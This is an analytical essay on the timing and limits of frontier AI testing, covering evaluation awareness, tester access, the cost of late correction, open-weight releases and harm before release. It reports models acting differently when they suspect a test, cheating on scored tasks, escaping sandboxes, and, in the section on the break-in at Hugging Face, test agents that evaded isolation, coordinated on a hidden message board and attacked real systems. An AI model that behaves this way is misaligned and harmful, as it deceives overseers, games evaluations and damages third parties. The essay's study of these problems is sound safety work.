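Models' abilities are very uneven. Leading systems answer expert-level science questions but still have trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a basic error in a long task. A tester therefore can't safely infer from success on one set of tasks that a model will succeed on others that look easier. Failure on one set doesn't reliably predict failure on another either. AISI found that a model's results could differ greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area was not enough to judge how much the model could help an attacker in another.

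Bengio and colleagues also find that models more often exploit loopholes in tests, getting a good score without doing what the tester intended. This can make a model look more capable than it is. Test scores can therefore be too high or too low, so a developer can't correct for the evaluation gap by adding a fixed amount to every score.

Waiting until the day before release doesn't close the gap between tests and real use, because the test still has a limited number of tasks, a scoring method and usually an artificial setting. Testers can make the setting more realistic, but Bengio and colleagues say it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

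### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien separates its effects on two kinds of evaluation. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, and a model that recognises one might score below its true ability. Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it conceals information from its user, and a model that recognises one might act more cooperatively than it would in real use. Better elicitation can help with the first problem. The second is harder to fix because the tester wants to know how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

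Good behaviour in a test becomes weaker evidence of safety when models can recognise tests. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, meaning that it would misbehave in real use. A safe model always passes the test, while an unsafe model that can't recognise tests passes 20% of the time. After a pass, the tester should lower the 10% to about 2%. Now suppose that an unsafe model would recognise 80% of tests and behave well in all of them. It would pass 84% of the time, so a pass should lower the tester's estimate only to about 8.5%. A failure would still prove that the model was unsafe, but an unsafe model would fail only 16% of tests instead of 80%.

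The 80% in this example is close to the rate AISI measured for Claude Opus 4.6. According to O'Brien, that model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who look for awareness only in a model's written reasoning will therefore miss much of it. In June 2026, Anthropic described evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 as significant and not always put into words.

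AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends). This does not show that the model was sure it was being tested, or that it acted differently as a result. It would also help to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work, because if it did so just as often, the suspicion would not make its behaviour in tests any less typical.

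In Anthropic's automated audit of model behaviour, an investigator with tools for examining the model's internal workings reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test internally and that this shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

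The 43% figure is more troubling than the 96% figure because it involves the model's choices as well as its suspicions. However, cheema notes that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse. Without that information, nobody can say how far to discount the audit's good results.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure such an effect directly. The experiment used a single task that tempted a model to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. Adding the line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, covered one obviously artificial setting, and is tentative by its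 author's own account, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other tasks.

Wider results from peralice show how a model's awareness of being tested could mislead a developer. Across a set of similar traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, roughly a third as often as Opus 5.5, which made it look much more honest. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, and peralice's impression was that it lied and exaggerated about as often as Opus 5.5. A developer who saw only the trap results would have overestimated the improvement.

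Bad behaviour in a test remains strong evidence, even if the model appears to think that nothing in the test is real. AISI researchers reached this conclusion after Mythos 5, during a security evaluation, tried to attack real people who had no part in it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

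Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. AISI adds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Testers rely heavily on reading a model's reasoning to work out why it behaved well, so this weakening could make test results harder to interpret.

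### How long outside testers get

Developers can test their own models for as long as they are willing to delay release. Outside testers depend on what the developer gives them. AISI has described three levels of testing, in which worrying or surprising results at one level lead to more intensive work at the next:

| Level | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
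| Standard | Elicitation designed for the particular model, new attacks on its safeguards and some probing by experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Extensive probing by experts, sometimes with uplift trials | Several weeks |

Many outside testers get less time than the upper levels require. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that the time ranged from none before release to more than 20 business days. AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. That is enough for automated tests but, by AISI's own estimate, not for a standard evaluation. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, sometimes days instead of weeks. O'Brien notes that uplift trials rarely fit into the period before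 release, so the evidence that most needs a finished model is often the first to be dropped.

Even when testers get many days, they may not be able to do much testing. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, according to Axios, and quickly reach the usage limit. They may also see very little of the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish "black-box" access, in which testers can only send requests and read the answers, from "white-box" access, in which they can also examine the model's internal activity and train it further. Testers with black-box access are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

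Recent evaluations of Claude models illustrate current practice. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access, including to the model's visible reasoning. METR ran only a few of its own tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, such as scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) recorded its observations on 23 September, 47 days before release, after testing an early snapshot. This gave Anthropic time to act on the results, but METR's evaluation "before deployment" did not test the finished product.

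Outside testers may also lack independence. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of both evaluations, although METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could also veto their outside review of part of its August risk report. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but they worked only from the company's own report. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced deeper access for independent evaluators. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. He attributes the short testing periods and limited access to this.

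Companies have reasons to restrict access. A tester could leak trade secrets or weaknesses in the safeguards, and longer evaluations take staff time and can interfere with release dates. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and a dedicated contact person. Even limited access can be useful. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1, for example, saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

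### What only use can show

Some information does not exist until many people use a model, and rare failures are the simplest example. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one conversation out of 100,000. A tester who runs 1,000 typical conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, and would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. If each of them had one conversation a week with a model like this, it would fail about 7,000 times a week.

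Testers can improve on these odds by searching where problems are likely, but they first need some idea of what they are looking for. For example, OpenAI's tests did not stop the release of a 2025 update to GPT-4o that turned out to flatter users excessively.

Even when the records exist, finding a rare event in them is hard. In 2026 Anthropic searched for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. All the known cases had occurred during security evaluations, when a mistake in the set-up connected the models to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found three incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but overlooked another set of transcripts containing a fourth, which had happened months earlier, in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about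 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for closer review by Claude, and the company found no other incidents as serious. Most of the transcripts did not come from comparable situations, so these figures do not give a failure rate for ordinary use, but they show how much material a company may have to search.

Misuse is difficult to reproduce in advance because attackers vary widely. A trial can include a few dozen people working on a few tasks, while a public model may attract thousands of would-be criminals with different skills, tools and plans. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks. They also describe AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe these are remain limited. Developers and researchers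 can learn about misuse after release, but only if somebody detects and records it.

Developers may also need to repeat capability tests after release. AISI suggests testing again when a developer makes a major update or connects new tools, and when outsiders find a new way to draw out capabilities or bypass safeguards.

Effects on society take longest to appear. Before release, testers can measure whether a model changes the beliefs of people in an experiment, but they can't observe what happens to employment when thousands of firms adopt it, or to people's judgement when they consult it every day. These effects depend on how many people use AI and how they adapt. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Researchers can make some comparisons between places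 with high and low adoption, but these places differ in many other ways, so researchers can't assume that AI caused the differences they find.

Monitoring after release is still immature. O'Brien cites a report by the US standards agency NIST that finds broad agreement on the need for monitoring but few established methods and no common terminology. So information about a model does not automatically accumulate as people use it.

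### Where waiting stops helping

How much a developer gains by waiting to test a model depends on the risk. For dangerous knowledge, a late checkpoint may already reveal most of what the model knows, so the main benefit of waiting is being able to test the safeguards. For long tasks such as cyberattacks, information should keep improving even after release. An uplift trial needs several weeks and a model that people can work with, so a thorough trial on a nearly finished version could reveal more about misuse than a few rushed days with the final one.

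Information about a model's tendency to misbehave may stop improving before release, or even get worse. The published figures show awareness of being tested rising from one Claude model to the next, but they don't track it through the training of a single model. If this awareness also grows during post-training, some behavioural tests would be more trustworthy on an earlier checkpoint, though the developer would have to weigh this against the chance that later training had changed the behaviour.

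Developers learn little about rare failures and effects on society before release, and more as use grows, provided that somebody is monitoring. However, this evidence is about the version people were using at the time, which the developer may have replaced by the time researchers have analysed the evidence.

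## Why acting on a late result costs more

A developer that discovers a danger late has fewer options than one that discovers it early, and the remaining options tend to take more time and effort. How much more depends on what has to change. A company can switch off a model on its own servers in an afternoon, but it may need months to train a replacement, and nobody can take back a model whose weights are public.

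### Entrenchment and control cost

*Speculating About Robot Moral Standing* quotes Collingridge's description of an entrenched technology as "so much part of the whole economic and social fabric" that people can hardly control it. When most people own cars, for example, shops and offices move to places reachable only by car, and a government that wants less traffic has to change the towns as well as the vehicles.

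Control cost covers only the expense of correcting a mistake. If an airliner has a design fault, the control cost includes grounding and repairing the fleet but not the deaths in a crash. Entrenchment raises the control cost, but a project such as a half-built dam can be expensive to correct before anyone depends on it.

When people can't estimate the control cost in advance, Collingridge advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that they lose less if they turn out to be wrong. Genus and Stirling add that he valued technologies insensitive to error, meaning that people can find and fix mistakes quickly and the mistakes make little difference to the final result. Stilgoe (2015), in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, describes Collingridge's broader aim as reducing "the roots of inflexibility".

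### Is frontier AI inflexible?

Collingridge used four signs to recognise technologies that would be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, high capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling explain that these features can make an established technology cheaper to run, but also make mistakes slow and expensive to correct. A single AI model shows these signs much less strongly than the industry that produces it.

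| Sign | A single frontier model | The industry's data centres and supply chains |
|---|---|---|
| Long lead time | Weeks or months of pretraining, followed by post-training | Often years, including power supply and chip factories |
| Large units | One base model may support several products, which share its flaws | A few very large sites provide much of the computing power |
| High capital needs | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Far more, and investors expect a return |
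| Specialised infrastructure | Needs specialised chips, but they can train a different model next month | Suits the present way of building AI and has few other uses |

Moonshot, a developer based in Beijing, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and an improved version, K3.1 Pro, 14 weeks later, which is far less time than it would take to replace a nuclear power station. Cancelling a training run also frees the chips for the next one, whereas a cancelled reactor leaves behind concrete that has no other use. The developer loses the electricity, the staff time and some weeks of the chips' working lives. It can also offer a model to a tenth of its customers, which has no equivalent for a dam because a partly built dam is useless.

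The infrastructure is much less flexible. *Expert Assessment* (2025), which examines AI's environmental risks, finds that AI's physical infrastructure and supply chains are difficult and costly to change once they exist. But large, expensive facilities can also make control easier, as with the reactors and airliners in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. A government can inspect a few huge data centres far more easily than a million laptops, and high capital needs limit the number of organisations that anyone would have to persuade or compel.

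### Money already spent

A developer can't recover the money it has spent on training, so that money shouldn't affect its decision about what to do next, but it often does. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on existential risk from AI, lists sunk costs among the causes of lock-in, the process by which a choice becomes difficult to reverse. It also lists organisational routines and the advantages of doing what everyone else does, and notes that these causes often matter more than whether the technology is superior. A manager who has defended a $300 million training run to the board also has personal reasons to hope that a worrying test result is a false alarm.

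Even a developer who ignores sunk costs needs a stronger reason to stop late in a project than early. Suppose a model will cost $400 million to build and be worth $500 million to the company once finished. Before training starts, the expected gain is $100 million, so the company should cancel if a test reveals a problem that would reduce the product's value by more than that, perhaps through lawsuits or expensive safeguards. Once the company has spent $380 million, it would gain $480 million by spending the remaining $20 million, so only a problem that reduced the product's value by more than $480 million would justify cancelling.

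The company is reasoning correctly, because $20 million for a $500 million product is a good deal. But this means that near the end it will go ahead despite a danger that would have led it to cancel the project at the start. The problem is worse when most of the harm would fall on outsiders, since the company may not count that harm at all.

### Retraining, and the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

How long a model takes to fix depends on where the fault came from. Adjusting a filter may take days. If the fault comes from post-training, the developer may have to repeat weeks of work, and if it comes from the pretraining data, a thorough repair could mean starting again. A developer that needs three months for pretraining and two for post-training loses one month of work if it discovers after a month that the data are unsuitable, but five if it discovers this at the end.

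Partway through developing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to reduce a dangerous skill. The company had found that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training expanded, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced this to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

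Moonshot then measured the effect by asking models to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the attacker chose. A version trained on the original data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81.0%. The older K3 had succeeded on 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

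The removal therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The change looks larger when measured by failures, since the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Someone who downloads the released model still gets a very capable hacking tool.

Moonshot made this change early in the development of K3.1 Pro, but Kimi's launch announcement describes that model as a post-trained version of K3, so the removal could not undo what K3 had already learned in pretraining. Filtering the pretraining data as well might have achieved more, but Moonshot would have had to repeat pretraining, the most expensive phase. The filtering might also have achieved little, because an expert programmer already has much of the knowledge that a hacker needs, and Moonshot wanted to keep the programming skill. Some abilities are hard to remove at any stage without damaging useful ones, and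 an early warning about them saves the developer less than the five-month example suggests.

### Lost ground to rivals

A delay hurts a company more when its competitors are close behind. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment. No security incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said the company would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

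The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week wait would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but the result is still a small fraction of six weeks. Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff can keep improving their methods while they wait and use the improvements when the run begins. The group estimates that even a 14-day wait before using a new model for research would have a larger effect if the company did this for every model.

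Both figures can be right, because Amodei was describing what a company risks by starting a major project six weeks late, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous AI would arrive. Anthropic may have given up a good deal commercially and postponed dangerous AI by a few days. But it delayed the run to improve security and alignment, and the two-to-three-day estimate does not measure how much those improved.

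In this case, Anthropic lost time to its rivals even though it acted before pretraining began, when it had no training run to throw away and no users to disappoint. A six-week pause would delay a developer by roughly six weeks at any stage. A late discovery causes a longer delay mainly when the developer has to redo work. If leading companies are a few months apart, repeating five months of training could move a company from first place to last.

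### Lost sales and dependent users

After release, a developer that withdraws a model also loses income and disrupts the lives of people who use it. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how quickly people can come to depend on a model. On 7 August 2025, about 15 months after GPT-4o first appeared, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed the option to choose older models. Users complained loudly. OpenAI reversed its decision for paying customers within days, as Ticong (2025) describes in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Willison (2025), a software developer, reported on his blog that by 12 August GPT-4o was back on the standard menu for everyone who paid.

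According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, OpenAI's Sam Altman seemed a bit surprised by how strongly people felt. He wrote that their attachment to particular AI models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies, and admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on in their work had been a mistake. He promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o.

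People depended on the model in at least two ways. Some had built it into their working routines, and a replacement that was better on average could still break a routine that relied on the old model's behavior. Others liked it. The first kind is familiar from other software, and OpenAI had already planned for it among developers. As Willison points out, the old models remained available through the developer API, with a published policy on when they would be retired. OpenAI had made no similar arrangement for ordinary users.

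OpenAI removed GPT-4o to simplify a product and had no safety reason to do so. Users might accept a withdrawal more readily if the company had found a serious danger, and the company would certainly have a stronger reason to resist their complaints. But a safety problem may also be part of what people like about a model, as the flattery in GPT-4o's update earlier that year plausibly was. Testers who found such a problem late would be asking the company to take away something its customers enjoyed.

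Promising users plenty of notice makes sense for ordinary product changes, but it can delay the response to an emergency. If a company wants to be able to withdraw a dangerous model overnight, it needs to tell users in advance that the promise has exceptions.

### Models that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights is the extreme case of the control problem. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) explains that once people have downloaded the files, the developer has much less power to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards than with a model on its own servers. Outsiders can modify the model, so someone with suitable data could try to train back the skills Moonshot removed. The developer can delete its own copy and publish a safer version, but it can't make people who downloaded the old one switch.

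No amount of money would recall the copies of a published model, so any remaining remedy has to work on something other than the model. For instance, if the model turns out to be good at exploiting a certain kind of software flaw, software companies can repair the flaws. But they can repair only the flaws they know about, in systems that somebody still maintains.

This makes the final days before the weights are published unusually important. Moonshot offered both K3 and K3.1 Pro through its own service first and planned to publish the weights 11 or 12 days later. During that gap, outsiders can test the finished model while the company can still withhold the weights. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly evaluated K3's hacking abilities, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the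 weights as still due for release. Eleven days is long enough for what AISI calls a standard evaluation, but its most intensive testing takes several weeks.

Some information will arrive after the gap closes. Constantin mentions that K3 attracted scrutiny in August, after the planned publication date, because it had escaped from a test sandbox and searched the internet for a benchmark's answers. The developer could have restricted access to a hosted model until it understood what had happened, but with a published model it could only warn people and try to do better next time.

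Moonshot's standard is not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It argues that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been publicly available for at least three months. Removing the data had a modest effect, but it may have mattered by this standard, because it took K3.1 Pro from above to below the 85.7% that DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash scored on Moonshot's test. A developer that follows this standard adds less to what attackers can already do. But the standard also permits more dangerous releases as other companies' models improve, and if several developers follow it, none of them has to decide how much hacking ability is too much for a model that nobody can withdraw.

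Publishing a model has benefits. Moonshot says that open models help more organisations find weaknesses in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. People who rely on a downloaded model can also keep it if the company changes its mind, whereas OpenAI was able to take GPT-4o away from its users. But this permanence means that the company can't impose its safeguards on a criminal's copy.

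### Switching off a hosted model

A strong objection to the premise that late action is slow and costly is that a company hosting its own model can block certain requests, limit access to trusted customers or withdraw the model entirely within hours. OpenAI, for example, changed the options available to ChatGPT users twice within a week. Most of the technologies Collingridge discussed could not be restricted or withdrawn so quickly. A government that regrets building a motorway can't easily close it while engineers work on an alternative.

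In some ways, a hosted model is much easier to control than Collingridge's power stations. The company can withdraw it quickly without tracking down individual copies, which stops new harm from people who use the company's service. It can also act on a suspicion first and investigate afterwards. Restricting one dangerous use may cause very little disruption if few customers need it.

But the company still loses sales while the model is unavailable, and its customers still have to change their routines. Retraining takes just as long, so rivals can still catch up. Withdrawal also can't undo a cyberattack or recover stolen weights. Theft would put the company in much the same position as a developer that had published the model, which helps explain why Anthropic was willing to delay a training run to improve security.

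Switching off the model quickly also depends on noticing the problem quickly. When discovery takes months, as it did with the January break-in that Anthropic at first overlooked, cutting the remedy from a week to an hour barely shortens the total delay.

A company can reduce the remaining costs by keeping an older model ready as a substitute, so that customers lose some quality but can continue working. Collingridge also advised keeping options open to avoid depending on one technology. Keeping a substitute ready requires spare computing power, though. When Altman restored GPT-4o, he said the larger GPT-4.5 would remain available only on the most expensive plan because it "costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run it. The substitute also has to be free of the fault. A problem inherited from K3's pretraining, for example, would probably affect both K3 and K3.1 Pro.

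### Changing the course of a company or an industry

Switching off one model does not help much if the problem lies in how a company builds all its models. Suppose testers find that a model hides its mistakes because of a training method the company has used for two years. If the company withdrew the model, it would still have the same method, the same staff expertise and a successor already in training. To fix the problem, it would have to develop a new method and perhaps accept worse products for a while.

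Changing the whole industry is harder still, because much of what would have to change lies outside any one company. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) warns that conflicts between AI's finances, capabilities and social effects can become fixed in investment commitments, organisational routines and market structures. It recommends evaluating such arrangements before they become hard to reverse. Benchmark scores cannot settle this kind of evaluation, which is much broader than testing a model.

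Collingridge used electricity to show how an industry can confirm its own forecasts, a process he called the hedging circle. Planners assumed that demand would grow and built extra power stations to avoid shortages. Consumers then used more electricity because it was plentiful, which made the forecast look correct and justified the next round of building. Something similar could happen with data centres if companies build them for expected demand and then look for uses to fill them. The extra use would be real, but it would not show that the original plan was the best one.

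He also saw competition between companies, countries or regional blocs as an obstacle to changing course. Genus and Stirling explain that competitors can become so certain of where a technology is going that they compete only to get there first and stop examining alternatives. Competition with other companies made a six-week delay damaging for Anthropic, and rivalry between countries makes a longer delay more damaging.

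Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports slowing down but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons include the danger of authoritarian states building AI first, AI's benefits, and his belief that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, and that it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

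Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States could not do it alone. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

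Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how dangerous advanced AI is and partly about how hard it is for a whole industry to change course. Amodei treats rivalry with authoritarian states as a fixed reason not to pause, while Lifland thinks countries may be able to reduce that rivalry by agreement. If Lifland is right, how hard it is to change course late depends on whether governments have prepared such an agreement before they need it. A company can withdraw its own model the day it receives an alarming test result, but governments can't negotiate a treaty that quickly.

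## Harm that can come before public release

Most of the harms Collingridge studied grew with use. Cars, for example, filled cities with smog only after they became common. For such harms, a test just before release comes at an awkward time for the developer but still precedes the damage. But an AI model may be able to do serious harm while a company is training it, testing it or using it internally, in which case a test timed to public release is already late. The closest of Parson's cases is the influenza research, where people feared an escape from the laboratory and there was no commercial product.

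### Theft, insiders and the model itself

In January 2025 METR argued that AI companies' safety policies relied too heavily on testing before public release. Carmakers crash-test new cars and toymakers check for choking hazards because these products mainly endanger the people who buy them. METR's premise is that a powerful AI model can endanger the public even when a company only has it or uses it internally, and METR gives three ways this could happen.

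Someone could steal the model's weights and use them without the company's filters. Only security can prevent this, though the company can use tests to work out how much security it needs. METR points out that training is much harder to reverse than release. A company can end the risks from a model's use by withdrawing it from customers or telling staff to stop using it, but the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist. The company therefore needs good security before it trains the model, when it can only forecast what the model will be able to do.

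Employees could also misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons. They may get access months before the public does, sometimes to versions without safeguards. METR adds that most people probably don't want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use a very powerful system.

The model itself could also do harm while pursuing a goal nobody intended. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, might sabotage research, copy their own weights to outside computers or persuade people to help them. METR thought this could happen even during training. This was the most speculative of the three possibilities when METR wrote.

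METR's argument also depends on the premise that tests before release come too late to prevent such harm. Whether they do depends on how long the company uses the model before testing it. A company that tests a model thoroughly on the day training ends, and releases it two months later, has tested it before nearly all internal use. The problem is tying the test to the release date, especially when there isn't one. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic says it evaluates such models anyway, but a rule that required tests only before release would never have applied to Model 2.

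METR asked developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also wanted them to forecast the abilities of future models and avoid building any that their safeguards could not handle. It asked them to secure the weights before training a more powerful model, and to monitor what their own staff and agents do. METR also called for companies to publish their policies on these matters and for whistleblowers to have much stronger protection. It still considered testing before public release necessary, because it can prevent many harms by outside users.

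The proposal's weak point is its reliance on forecasts. Forecasters greatly underestimated AI performance on the Cybench security contests in 2025, and hacking is one of the abilities that would make a stolen model most dangerous. An earlier deadline therefore makes the information problem worse. Testing before internal use avoids much of this difficulty because the company has a model to test by then.

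### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The tests measured how well several models could attack software. OpenAI (2026) said that it had reduced the models' safeguards to find the limit of their abilities, and that the most capable of them was a research prototype never intended for public release.

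The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got round both restrictions, shared what they found on an improvised message board, and began breaking into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, after the agents had also gained control of one of its research clusters. The company connected the two events the next day.

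OpenAI then invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Many had impossible tasks because the test's designers had included software flaws that nobody could exploit. The agents already had a way to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, but they assumed the scoring system would check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents refused to take part, but many joined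 in despite writing in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week in July and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise. The researchers did not examine the earlier training incidents, so the evidence about those comes only from OpenAI.

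According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents first used a shared internal service to leave each other messages during training in May. A team noticed this in late May, along with forbidden internet access. When the service broke down in early July, the security team repaired it, but the people in charge did not know about the message board or understand its significance. After the tests resumed, the agents built another message board.

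OpenAI therefore had a useful early warning more than seven weeks before the alert that led it to stop the tests, but the warning didn't reach the people who could have acted on it. This differs from Collingridge's information problem, which is about what nobody can yet know. OpenAI also had monitoring software that it used on many other training runs and on most internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

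Similar incidents have happened elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions escapes from test environments at Anthropic and Meta, and 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded during its own security tests. Two of the 19 involved an OpenAI model and the rest involved Anthropic's models, mostly Mythos 5. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

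### When the test itself is dangerous

To measure the most a model can do, testers have to remove the safeguards that limit it. They give it hard tasks, let it work for a long time and record whether it succeeds. The test version can therefore be much more dangerous than the version customers will get. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks its surroundings during this kind of evaluation. Adding the instructions and supporting software from the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the rate of attacks more than a hundredfold.

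The danger grows with the number of runs. If one run in 100,000 ends in a serious escape, a company that makes 50,000 runs has about a 39% chance of at least one, even if the runs are independent. The runs at OpenAI were not independent, because agents that found a way out shared it with the rest.

Good elicitation therefore makes testing riskier. Removing a model's safeguards shows testers more of what a thief or a skilled attacker could do with it, but they then have to rely on the isolated environment to prevent harm. That environment becomes harder to secure as models improve. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builder.

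Testing earlier reduces the danger to the extent that a half-trained model is less capable, but some danger remains, since the first warnings at OpenAI came during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, concluded that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He expects a capable model with bad aims to do damage during training or internal tests. For this reason, some evaluators want outsiders to test models during training.

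Developers can at least check the environment before they test the model in it. After its own incidents, Anthropic asked organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced security safeguards to follow new practices, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic asked them to first have the model try to escape under close supervision and without internet access, and to confirm that every task has a solution. During the real test, they should tell the model what is off limits and run a monitor that stops it if it crosses those limits. These precautions address known causes of the 2026 incidents, but a more capable model may find a route that nobody checked.

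### What the companies paused

OpenAI shut down the main model involved, encrypted its weights and restricted researchers' access. It could do this easily because the model had no customers. It also stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and then approved each kind of work separately. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The break-in was one reason for the slowdown. Another was early evidence that Astra, OpenAI's next major model, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy.

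Anthropic paused outside security evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and most of the training had resumed by the end of August. The company had spent months improving the security of its training and of its staff's use of agents, but concluded that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outsiders.

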